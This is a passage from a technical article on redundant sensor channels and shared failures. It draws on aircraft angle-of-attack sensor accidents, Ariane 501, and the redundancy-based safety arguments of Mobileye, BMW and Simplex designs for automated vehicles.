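All these methods estimate the average error rate of a channel or model, but a controller needs a bound on the error in the current estimate, usually when the channels agree.

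In the earlier example with a shared error, all three channels agree in 78% of cases. An engineer who takes the estimated accuracies of 0.952, 0.906 and 0.906 and assumes independence would expect the unanimous answer to be wrong in about 0.05% of those cases. It is actually wrong in 6.5% of them, about 120 times as often, even though the estimate of channel 1's overall error rate was off by only a factor of two.

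The earlier limit on undetected errors depends on the probability that both channels are faulty at the same time. Methods that assume independence cannot provide evidence for that probability, because they simply set it to the product of the two channels' individual fault probabilities. A method that also estimates dependence can provide such evidence, but only if its model of dependence is right.

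For distances, there is a further gap between an error rate and a bound in metres. Three channels can reveal the typical size of each other's errors through the variance of their differences, a technique that specialists also use to compare precise clocks. If the errors are independent, the variance V₁₂ of the difference between channels 1 and 2 is the sum of their error variances, so

error variance of channel 1 = (V₁₂ + V₁₃ − V₂₃) / 2.

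With V₁₂ = 0.13 m², V₁₃ = 0.20 m² and V₂₃ = 0.25 m², channel 1's error variance is 0.04 m², a typical error of 0.2 m. If its errors also average zero, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 4% of them exceed 1 m. The bound doesn't identify those readings or limit how large their errors can be. The variance also omits any error that all three channels share, because shared error cancels when the channels are compared.

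Engineers can detect frequent shared errors by labelling a small number of frames on which every channel agrees. In the three-channel example, if the channels erred independently, about one in 2,000 unanimous answers would be wrong. With the shared error, 100 unanimous frames would contain six or seven wrong answers on average, so labelling them would almost certainly show that the estimates are wrong. A sample this small would almost certainly miss a shared error that occurs in only one frame in a million.

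## Accidents in which agreeing sensors were wrong

A shared error too rare to appear in a small labelled sample can still cause an accident. Investigators can then work out the true state from recordings and wreckage, and compare it with what each channel measured. Two such investigations concern an aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls.

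An Airbus A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, each with a vane on the fuselage that turns to line up with the airflow. The flight computers use the measured angle to protect against a stall. As the angle rises, they stop trimming the nose upwards, then apply maximum thrust, then hold the angle below the stalling value, however hard the pilot pulls on the sidestick.

### Perpignan, 2008

On 27 November 2008, an A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France as XL Airways Germany flight 888T. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes it as a flight to check the aircraft's systems at the end of a lease, before the aircraft's return to Air New Zealand. Two XL Airways pilots were at the controls, and an Air New Zealand pilot sat behind them and read out the checks.

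Three days earlier, maintenance workers had rinsed dust off the newly painted fuselage without covering the sensors, and water had entered sensors 1 and 2. The maintenance manual calls for tape over the gaps around the vanes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Electric heating keeps ice off the vanes but doesn't warm the inside of the sensor bodies. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), a paper by two BEA investigators, reports a test in which a high-pressure jet pushed a small amount of water into a sensor, enough to block it once frozen.

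The water froze about 20 minutes after take-off, at 32,000 ft. According to the BEA findings that Albright (2016) reproduces, the vanes stopped within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2° and 3.8°. The readings were similar because both vanes were correctly measuring the same steady airflow when they froze.

At first, the readings were still roughly right. A stuck channel exceeds its error bound, and so becomes faulty, only when the true value moves far enough from the reading. After that, every change in the true angle added the same error to both sensors, much like the common offset in the two-channel example.

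Air traffic controllers had refused the crew's request for test manoeuvres, so the crew decided to demonstrate the stall protection on the way back to Perpignan, at about 4,000 ft instead of the 14,000 ft given in the Airbus manual. The captain reduced the engines to idle and let the speed fall. The true angle of attack rose, but the two frozen vanes stayed near 4°, so the protection never activated.

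The limit speeds on the pilots' displays were wrong too, for a reason that follows from the formula for lift. In level flight, lift equals weight, and lift is proportional to V² × C(α), where V is the airspeed and C(α) is a coefficient that grows with the angle of attack α. An aircraft of the same weight would therefore reach a limiting angle α_lim at the speed

V_lim = V × √(C(α) / C(α_lim)).

If the measured α is frozen, the square root is constant. If it is 0.7, for example, the calculated limit is 112 knots when the aircraft flies at 160 knots, and 77 knots when it has slowed to 110. The limit falls with the speed, so the aircraft never appears to reach it. BEA likewise found that the displayed limits in the recorded data were too low and directly proportional to the airspeed.

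Sensor 3, which was still working, triggered the stall warning at 99 knots, with the nose pitched up by 18.6°. By then, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to its full nose-up position. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the sidestick forward, and at first the aircraft recovered some speed.

The rolling and pitching made the airspeed readings diverge, and the flight control system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers. It switched to a basic mode without automatic trim. The captain did not adjust the trim by hand and reduced thrust only briefly, and the sidestick could not counter the nose-up effect of the high thrust and trim. The aircraft hit the sea 62 seconds after the first stall warning, killing all seven people on board.

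BEA attributed the accident to the crew's loss of control during an improvised demonstration, while the blocked sensors prevented the protection from activating. It listed the low height, the heavy workload and the crew's failure to notice the stabiliser's position among the contributing factors. The agreement between the frozen sensors was necessary for the crash, but would not have caused it without the demonstration.

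### How the computers treated the third sensor

Comparing sensors 1 and 2 could not have revealed the fault, since their readings differed by only 0.4°. Comparing them with sensor 3 could have revealed it once the aircraft slowed down, but whether that helps depends on what the computers do with the difference.

The German accident investigation agency's interim report on a later incident (BFU, 2015) describes the rule on the A321, a longer aircraft from the same family. The computers calculate the mean of the three angles and reject any sensor whose reading differs from the mean by more than a threshold. As long as they accept both sensors 1 and 2, they use only those two in further calculations.

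Suppose that sensors 1 and 2 both read a, and sensor 3 reads c. The mean is (2a + c)/3, so sensor 3 differs from it by ⅔|c − a| and each of the others by ⅓|c − a|. Sensor 3 therefore crosses the threshold first, whether it is the only faulty sensor or the only correct one, as it was in the earlier example of Marzullo's method with a true value of 18.

Under the second part of the rule, sensor 3 has no influence on the stall protection even before the computers reject it. If the A320 at Perpignan followed the same rule, its protection would have failed whether or not the difference had reached the threshold. Sensor 3 was a spare, meant to take over after the computers rejected one of the first two.

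Both the fault limit of one and the independence assumption failed at Perpignan, because a single rinse had disabled two of the three sensors.

Another comparison did detect the problem. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The results differed, and a cockpit screen displayed a message to check the weight, which the crew did not notice. They could also have compared the displayed limit speeds with the minimum speeds in their written programme of checks, but they started the demonstration without reading out those minimum speeds.

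The weight comparison caught the error because the second calculation did not depend on the vanes. But detecting an error helps little if the only response is a message that a busy crew can overlook.

BEA made four safety recommendations. According to David and Sartorius, they covered flights without paying passengers, the testing of on-board equipment, the consequences of changes in flight control mode, and recovery from an approaching stall. The rule for comparing the sensors was not among these subjects. The investigators had found that laboratory tests of whether equipment kept water out could use different installation conditions from those on the aircraft, but they did not consider this a contributing factor. Two years after the accident, the European aviation regulator EASA issued guidance on functional check flights.

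### Lufthansa flight 1829, 2014

Six years later, on 5 November 2014, two of the three sensors froze on a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people on board. The BFU reports that the aircraft took off from Bilbao in rain at 07:48. Eight minutes later, during the climb, the reading from sensor 1 stopped changing at 4.2°. The reading from sensor 2 stopped changing a minute after that, at 4.6°.

The frozen readings were dangerous because they were too high. The stall protection activates at a lower angle of attack as the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound) rises. At Mach 0.675, the threshold was 4.2°. The computers' value was about 4.5°, so they treated a normal climb as an approaching stall.

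When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot at 08:03:52, the protection immediately pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft still reached a descent rate of 4,000 ft per minute. The captain then took over and pulled the sidestick all the way back, and the aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 ft after losing some 4,000 ft.

The computers rejected sensor 3, the only correct one, at 08:04:54. The protection had activated 62 seconds earlier, so the rejection did not cause the descent. Before the rejection, the computers had accepted all three sensors but used only the two frozen ones.

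The fault message that followed named sensor 3. The airline's technicians first suggested by text message that the crew look up the three angles and switch off the third air data unit if necessary. The crew switched it off, but nothing changed, and they switched it back on. Meanwhile, the captain had to keep pulling the sidestick more than halfway back to hold the altitude.

After studying the readings, the technicians suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. At 08:59, almost an hour after the descent began, the crew switched off the second air data unit. The computers had already rejected the third unit, so the flight control system had too few units for its normal mode and turned off the stall protection. The autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely.

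The fault limit had failed in the same way as at Perpignan, but the error had the opposite effect. This matters for designers who hope that a more cautious way of combining the readings would solve the problem:

| Rule for combining the three readings | Perpignan: true angle above the frozen readings | Lufthansa: true angle below the frozen readings |
|---|---|---|
| Use the highest | uses the correct sensor | uses a frozen sensor |
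| Use the middle one | uses a frozen sensor | uses a frozen sensor |
| Use the lowest | uses a frozen sensor | uses the correct sensor |

Errors in either direction are dangerous here, unlike in the braking car. A reading that is too low can leave a stall undetected, and one that is too high can force the aircraft into a dive. No fixed choice among the three readings protects against both.

Comparing each sensor's readings with its earlier ones could have helped, because this check doesn't require the sensors to disagree. The two readings stayed constant for about an hour and a half while the aircraft climbed, turned, dived and levelled off, although the true angle must have changed. The check would still need to distinguish a frozen vane from a working one that barely moves in a very smooth cruise.

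The sensor manufacturer examined all three sensors with BFU present and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. BFU's interim report does not explain why two vanes on the A321 froze a minute apart, whereas investigators of the Perpignan accident traced the common cause to the rinsing water.

About a month after the incident, Airbus warned airlines that two or three sensors could freeze at the same angle. If they did, rising speed might cause a descent that the crew could not stop even by pulling the sidestick fully back. Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three air data units, and EASA made the procedure mandatory the next day. The procedure works whichever sensors are frozen, because it turns off the protection that relies on them.

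EASA's later directive, *AD 2015-0087* (2015), superseded the emergency procedure and covered the replacement of angle-of-attack sensors across the A320 family. A corresponding US Department of Transportation rule required airlines to replace certain sensors, and to inspect others and test their heating.

### Air France 447, 2009

Ice can also affect several sensors without making them agree. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes on an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. These tubes measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes BEA's description of a "temporary inconsistency between the measured airspeeds". The flight control system rejected the data, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections.

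The probes had not failed independently here either, since one patch of weather had affected several of them. But the computers compared the airspeeds, found that they differed, and stopped relying on them.

The fallback, another premise of the earlier safety argument for the braking car, failed next. With the automation gone, the safety of the flight depended on the pilots flying by hand at high altitude without a reliable airspeed, although the airspeed on the captain's side of the cockpit was invalid for only 29 seconds. The two co-pilots at the controls had not been trained to fly by hand in these conditions. BEA found that inappropriate control inputs destabilised the flight path, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

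The icing problem was known before the crash. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Airbus and Air France had begun modifying the probes but had not yet changed those on this aircraft. EASA had recognised how serious the icing events were but had not made the modification mandatory.

### Ariane 5 flight 501, 1996

Two channels can also fail together with no damage to either. The first Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which calculate a vehicle's motion from its accelerations and rotations. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that the flight was normal for 36 seconds, until both systems failed simultaneously. The rocket veered off course and broke up at an altitude of about 3,700 m.

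The units ran the same software, which Ariane 5 had inherited from Ariane 4. One part of it aligned the units before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds afterwards because of a requirement that applied only to Ariane 4. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the software stopped with an error. The programmers had protected similar conversions nearby, but not this one.

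Marzullo's method tolerates a detectable failure like this one as long as one unit still works. But units running identical software fail at the same point when given the same motion, so the assumption that at most one would fail was false once the rocket's designers chose its trajectory.

The assumption about a "good" channel had failed too, because each unit worked as intended only at speeds that Ariane 4 could reach. Comparing the two units would not have exposed this limit, since both were right until they stopped. Investigators later reproduced the failure in a simulation, so running the software with Ariane 5's planned trajectory before the flight would have revealed the problem. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, recommended switching off the alignment software immediately after lift-off.

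### Why automated cars have few comparable cases

The A321's flight recorder stored 823 quantities, including the angle from each sensor, so investigators could see which sensors had frozen and when. Public records on automated cars rarely allow such a reconstruction. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes Waymo cars' entry into freeway construction zones to failing to recognise the zone, giving other hazards too much priority, or both. It doesn't give separate results for the camera, lidar and radar, so readers can't tell whether all three missed the same cones or the software misinterpreted what they had detected.

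NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on another 2026 Waymo recall, describes a car that detected flood water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. A better agreement check would not have prevented this, because the perception system worked and the error was in the car's response.

The lack of recorded data is a wider problem. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a US government investigation of two crashes into stationary vehicles, concludes that without federal recording requirements, critical information remains inconsistent and inaccessible to investigators. Until recordings include each channel's output, investigators may be unable to tell a crash in which two channels made the same mistake from other perception failures.

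### From single cases to failure rates

One well-documented accident is enough to disprove the claim that two of three sensors never fail together. Investigators can also trace how a shared failure arose, which a statistical model can't do. The Perpignan accident showed that two vanes can freeze at a correct reading and both become wrong later, a failure that engineers might miss if they considered only broken or noisy sensors.

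Accident reports cannot show how often agreement was right, because nobody investigates the flights on which agreeing sensors were correct. They also omit many shared failures that did no harm. At Perpignan, the sensors had been frozen for about 40 minutes before the stall. Without the low-speed demonstration, the aircraft might have landed normally and the frozen sensors might have gone unnoticed.

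After the Lufthansa incident, BFU looked for the missing data and received analyses of recorded flights that showed how often individual sensors had produced inappropriately constant readings. The analyses used different algorithms in different contexts, and BFU did not fully know how they worked, so it left the probability of a similar incident to its further investigation. Even a complete count of frozen sensors would miss cases where two sensors shared an error but kept moving normally.

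## How automated vehicles argue safety from redundancy

Proving that an automated vehicle is safe by driving alone takes too long, so several companies and research groups argue from the vehicle's design instead. If its separate perception channels rarely fail together, modest tests of each channel can support a strong safety claim about the whole car. Developers therefore need evidence about shared failures before their cars cause accidents.

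### Mobileye's majority vote

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published an early version of this argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They start from human drivers' rate of about one fatal accident per million hours. They assume that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, which gives a target of 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour. Testing the whole system against that target would take more than a billion hours, or a year of driving by 3.3 million cars.

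Their solution is to build three subsystems independently, each with a different technology. Each subsystem decides whether the current situation is dangerous, and the car treats it as safe if at least two of them find no danger. A subsystem can make two kinds of serious mistake. It can overlook a real danger, which is called a miss, or report a danger that isn't there, which is called a ghost. A ghost could make the car brake hard in front of other traffic.

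Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't require full independence. They define two mistakes as "one side c-approximate independent" if

P(both happen) ≤ c × P(first) × P(second).

With c = 1, the mistakes coincide no more often than independent ones would. With c = 2, they may coincide twice as often.

Suppose that each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p. The vote misses it only if at least two subsystems do. There are three pairs, so the vote's miss probability is at most 3cp². The same reasoning gives 3cp² for ghosts, and adding the two gives

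P(miss or ghost) ≤ 6cp².

If p is 10⁻⁵ per hour and c is 1, the result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that around 10⁵ examples are enough to test each subsystem, instead of the 10⁹ needed to test the whole system.

That figure is slightly optimistic, because a subsystem with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ mistakes per hour has a 37% chance of completing 100,000 hours without one. The developer would need about 300,000 mistake-free hours for 95% confidence. The saving is still very large if c is close to 1.

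### How much dependence the argument allows

The earlier formula for two correlated networks shows how c depends on the correlation ρ between two subsystems' mistakes: c = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p. For p = 10⁻⁵:

| Correlation ρ | c | Upper limit on the vote's mistakes, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.00001 | 2 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.0001 | 11 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.01 | about 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

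With a correlation of 0.01, the limit is 600 times the target. If all three subsystems fail whenever any two do, the actual rate is a third of the limit, still 200 times the target.

To meet the target, c can be at most 1.67, so the correlation must stay below about seven in a million. Testing the subsystems separately can't show that it does. As in Gottschalk and colleagues' calculation, counting coincident mistakes would save no data. Each pair of subsystems would need about 18 billion hours without one, compared with three billion for the whole system. Engineers therefore need another reason to believe c is small.

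Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect different sensors to make approximately independent errors because the sensors work in physically different ways. Radar works well in bad weather but can err around irrelevant metal objects, while a camera is less reliable in bad weather but handles those objects better. They accept that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both camera and lidar, but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report ghosts, objects that aren't there, because its pulses reflect off particles in the air. Since they count misses and ghosts separately, they still expect approximate independence in such weather.

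They also consider fog that makes two subsystems report objects that aren't there. They argue that an unnecessary emergency stop would not be dangerous then, because the affected subsystems would already have made the car drive slowly.

This reasoning explains why some shared failures are less likely, but it doesn't cover a small, distant or half-hidden object that gives every sensor a weak signal. The camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues tested missed the same objects about 1.8 times as often as they would if their misses were independent, even within 10 m of the car. Those detectors failed far more often than Mobileye's argument allows, so their c of about 1.8 doesn't carry over to better detectors. For those, c could be much higher, up to 1/p, which is 100,000 for subsystems that fail once in 100,000 hours.

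### Mobileye's later designs

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two channels instead of the earlier three subsystems. One channel uses only cameras, and the other uses only radar and lidar. Each builds its own complete model of the surroundings, and the company ran separate fleets of development cars to check that each channel could drive alone. Mobileye contrasts this with the common practice of fusing all the sensors into one model, in which each sensor may supply something the others lack and none is a true backup.

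Amnon Shashua, the chief executive, compared the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. Two phones with different software seldom crash at the same moment, but both would fail if they were submerged in water together.

Mobileye expects separating the channels to reduce the test data needed from millions of hours to tens of thousands. But with only two channels, a majority vote can't settle a disagreement. If the car responds whenever either channel reports a danger, it misses a danger only when both channels miss it, but a false detection in either channel can make it react unnecessarily. If each channel produces one false detection per 1,000 hours, the two together would cause up to two unnecessary reactions per 1,000 hours.

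A majority vote also needs a yes-or-no question. Three systems that estimate the shape of a lane may give three slightly different curves, so there is no majority. In a set of slides, Mobileye proposes a method called Primary-Guardian-Fallback for such cases. The Primary and the Fallback each predict where the lane is, and the Guardian checks the Primary's prediction. The car uses the Primary's prediction if the Guardian accepts it, and the Fallback's if not.

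The car follows a wrong lane in only three cases:

- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it.
- The Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects it, and the Fallback is wrong too.
- The Primary is right, the Guardian rejects it by mistake, and the Fallback is wrong.

Each case requires two mistakes, so the error probability is again proportional to p² if mistakes are independent. Mobileye therefore treats the method as a generalised majority vote. Like a majority vote, it can fail when one cause misleads two channels. If old markings at a construction site mislead both the Primary and the Guardian, the car follows the wrong lane even if the Fallback is right.

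Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, no longer rest the safety claim on a failure rate alone. They require an automated car to fail no more often than human drivers, but they also require the developer to eliminate "unreasonable" risks and state openly how it separates them from reasonable ones. A shared failure that engineers could have foreseen might violate the second requirement even if it were rare enough to meet the first.

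### BMW's two-out-of-three example

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW developed and obtained approval for its first Level 3 system, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3, the car drives itself and the driver may look away, but has to take over when asked. Werling and colleagues warn that their examples sacrifice some realism for clarity, especially in the numbers.

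In one example, the car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. The sensor that never missed could still have a small failure rate, so the engineers estimate each rate as (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002.

If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss is

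p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

To reach the same estimate by testing only the combined system, the engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as much data. Werling and colleagues assume independence "in this first analysis" because the sensors are a camera, a lidar and a radar.

The miss counts alone do not show whether the sensors failed together. Sensor 2 missed one pedestrian and sensor 3 missed two. If both sensors missed the same pedestrian, the vote would have failed once in 1,000 encounters. By the same estimation rule, its failure probability would be 2/1,002, or about 0.2%, about 180 times the figure that assumes independence.

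Even if no two misses coincided in 1,000 encounters, the data would support an estimated failure rate of only 1/1,002 for the vote. The further reduction to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ comes from assuming that the misses are independent. An engineer who has recorded all three sensors in the same encounters should therefore check which misses overlap before multiplying the rates.

### Shared influences in BMW's analysis

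Werling and colleagues then use a Bayesian network to model how performance depends on shared conditions. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. Two channels with no arrow between them are independent once the values of their shared causes are known, just as two programs are independent on a given input in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

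Rain is their main example of a shared cause. It shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles, and it makes the road slippery, so the car needs more room to stop. Suppose detection is late on 2% of occasions and stopping distances are long on 2%. If the two were independent, they would coincide on 0.04% of occasions. If heavy rain causes both, they could coincide on the full 2%, 50 times as often.

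Checking whether the sensors agree would not reveal this danger, because all three could measure the obstacle's position correctly but too late for the brakes to stop the car.

The network can include only causes that the engineers know about, so they first run experiments to find out which conditions matter. Changing one condition at a time can be misleading. Werling and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated measurements from the formula

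y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + random noise,

where each x is a condition set to −1 or +1. If x₃ stays at −1, the two terms that contain x₂ cancel, and x₂ appears to have no effect. In their example, 100 tests that changed one condition at a time failed to identify x₂. A set of 96 tests that covered every combination of four conditions found it, along with its interaction with x₃.

The same thing could happen with perception channels. Darkness or a wet road alone might cause few failures, but reflections on a wet road at night could make several channels fail together. If nobody tests that combination, the network will treat the resulting failures as independent.

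### How the channels work in the car

BMW's framework derives a limit on failures from each dangerous scenario. In one, a vehicle has stopped partly in the car's lane, and the car ahead swerves around it. Werling and colleagues assume that this happens once every 50 hours and that a collision causes a severe injury 10% of the time. If the scenario may cause at most one such injury per billion hours, the system can fail to react with probability at most

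10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Showing this directly would take about two million successful trials. The proposed alternative uses three channels, based on radar, camera and lidar. Each channel tracks objects and checks whether the car is keeping a safe distance, which depends on its speed. A channel requests emergency braking if it detects an object in the lane that is too close, and the car brakes if at least two channels request it.

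Three independent channels would meet the limit if each failed no more than about four times in 10,000. Testers could show this with roughly 2,400 failure-free trials per channel, but the correlation between the channels would again have to be very small. If each channel failed once in 10,000 encounters, the system would be certain to stay within the limit as long as the correlation was no more than about 0.0016.

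The three channels also share some inputs, such as the car's own speed, which they all use to calculate the safe distance. If the measured speed is 10% too low, every channel calculates a braking distance that is 19% too short, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The simplified example leaves out errors in the car's measured speed and estimated lane position. It also assumes that separate monitors deal with extreme weather and broken components by handing over to the driver or bringing the car to a safer state.

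In BMW's production system, a "comfort channel" normally drives the car using all the sensors together. Each individual sensor channel calculates its own safety constraint, and if the car violates at least two of these constraints, it switches to a safe fallback path. The separate channels therefore limit the harm the comfort channel can do.

### Replacing the vote with a verified channel

Other designs rely on one simple channel whose behaviour engineers can analyse in full. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked at four fatal crashes with public investigation reports and found that the automated system had failed to detect an obstacle or ignored it in each one. Their design therefore concentrates on detecting obstacles, without classifying them.

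A safety layer with the kind of classical lidar algorithm described earlier overrides the learned system if it misses an obstacle that the car could hit. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ ax + b,

where a and b depend on the lidar and its settings. This condition also gives a speed limit. With the invented values a = 0.002 and b = 0.02 m, the algorithm detects every 10 cm obstacle within 40 m. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in that distance from about 79 km/h, if nothing delays it.

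Unlike a vote, this argument doesn't require the two channels to fail independently. If the verified detector meets its condition, it will detect the obstacle even in a scene where the learned system always fails. But the argument then depends entirely on the conditions under which the proof holds.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the safety layer less cautious by letting it use one output of the learned system, the position of the lane. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane that the learned system missed, but it only releases the throttle for one in the next lane. In ten simulated runs past an obstacle in the next lane, the older design completed the route once and the new one seven times. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both designs stopped the car in time in every run, while the car always crashed with the learned system alone.

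The paper proves that the safety layer may use this output because lane detection is "independent" of obstacle detection, meaning that neither function uses the other's output, directly or through other functions. Their failures need not be statistically independent, because both functions use the same sensor inputs and a damaged or dazzled camera could make both wrong.

Suppose both functions fail. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error leads directly to unsafe driving, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. By the paper's formulas, the probability of unsafe driving is f₁ in the older design and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ in the new one. With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, it rises from 10% to about 50%. The paper's guarantee excludes every case with faulty lane detection, including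 this one, but a shared sensor problem could make this case common.

*Connected Dependability Cage* combines the majority check described earlier with two other protections. An anomaly monitor examines camera images for scenes unlike the training data. If it finds one, the car is meant to switch to a lidar program that uses no machine learning. This program groups lidar points that are close together and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.

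The researchers tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera model classified it as a truck, the lidar model didn't recognise a vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop. With only two models to compare, the monitor couldn't determine which one was correct.

In another test, a person lay on the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. After retraining on the recording, the system recognised the person, and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. The researchers tested each monitor separately and did not test the switch to the fallback program.

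The system records a scene only when the models disagree or the anomaly monitor raises an alarm, so retraining on these recordings might not correct mistakes the models share in familiar-looking scenes.

These three designs depend on different things continuing to work:

| Design | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | The lidar meets the conditions of the detection proof. Data always arrives complete and on time. The brakes work. Obstacles are standing still or moving away. |
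| Synergistic Simplex | The same, and no sensor fails. Lane detection is also correct. |
| Connected Dependability Cage | Most of the learned models are right about nearby objects, or the anomaly monitor notices that the scene is unfamiliar. The lidar fallback then works. |

### What the standards ask

ISO 26262, a functional safety standard, covers faults in hardware and software. Engineers give each safety requirement a level from A to D, with D the strictest. They may split a level D requirement between two redundant parts at level B if the parts are sufficiently independent. To support a claim of independence, they analyse dependent failures and look for common causes, such as a shared power supply or the same software error in both parts.

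According to Werling and colleagues, this split also requires each part to be able to fulfil the original requirement alone. Perception channels have trouble meeting this condition. For example, a camera channel that occasionally misses a pedestrian can't meet it, however independent it is. BMW therefore has to develop every channel to the original level, even though the vote protects the car from an error in any one of them.

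ISO 26262 expects engineers to correct every error they find. That works for software bugs, but not for a perception system that will always miss some pedestrians in new conditions.

ISO 21448 covers dangerous behaviour that occurs when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor performs poorly in a particular scene. For Level 3 and above, it suggests dividing the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components. Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do this. ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning, assumes that engineers have already done it.

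When engineers divide the vehicle's safety target among its perception channels, they also have to set a limit on how often the channels may fail together. Otherwise, the vehicle can miss its target even if every channel meets its own.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. It does not prescribe particular sensors. A company that relies on redundancy has to argue in its safety case that a common cause will not make the redundant channels fail together.

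### The dispute over extra sensor types

Tesla disputes that a second type of sensor makes a car safer. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argued on the social network X in August 2025 that lidar and radar reduce safety because it is unclear which sensor to trust when they disagree with the cameras. Tesla had removed radar from its cars in 2021.

Musk raises a real problem, since when two channels disagree, there is no way to tell from them alone which is wrong. Even with three, a badly chosen rule can reject the correct sensor, as happened on the Lufthansa A321.

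If a camera misses a pedestrian and a lidar detects one, the car can tell from the conflict that something is wrong. Without the lidar, the camera would still miss the pedestrian, but the car would have no warning. With their voting rules, Mobileye and BMW try to decide in advance which channel the car should follow in a conflict, but these rules require a third channel and an assumption about shared failures.

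Waymo, whose robotaxis use cameras, lidar and radar, disagrees with Tesla and holds that cameras alone can't support fully autonomous driving, according to the title of TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can't support fully autonomous driving systems*. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov contrasted the two companies' approaches in an August 2026 keynote (Prior, 2026, *Waymo Co-CEO Challenges Tesla's Camera-Only Robotaxi Approach*).

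In October 2026, Musk said that hard-to-see pets limit Tesla's robotaxi service at night (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). His example was grey kittens (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night*). Darkness affects all the cameras at once, so several of them could agree that the road is empty when a kitten is on it. Restricting service hours avoids this problem without adding a channel that works in the dark.

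Lambert argues that lidar and radar can handle such cases. Lidar works in the dark, but a kitten is small, so under the detection condition in Perception Simplex, the algorithm is certain to detect it only when the car is close enough. Whether the car can stop within that distance depends on its speed.
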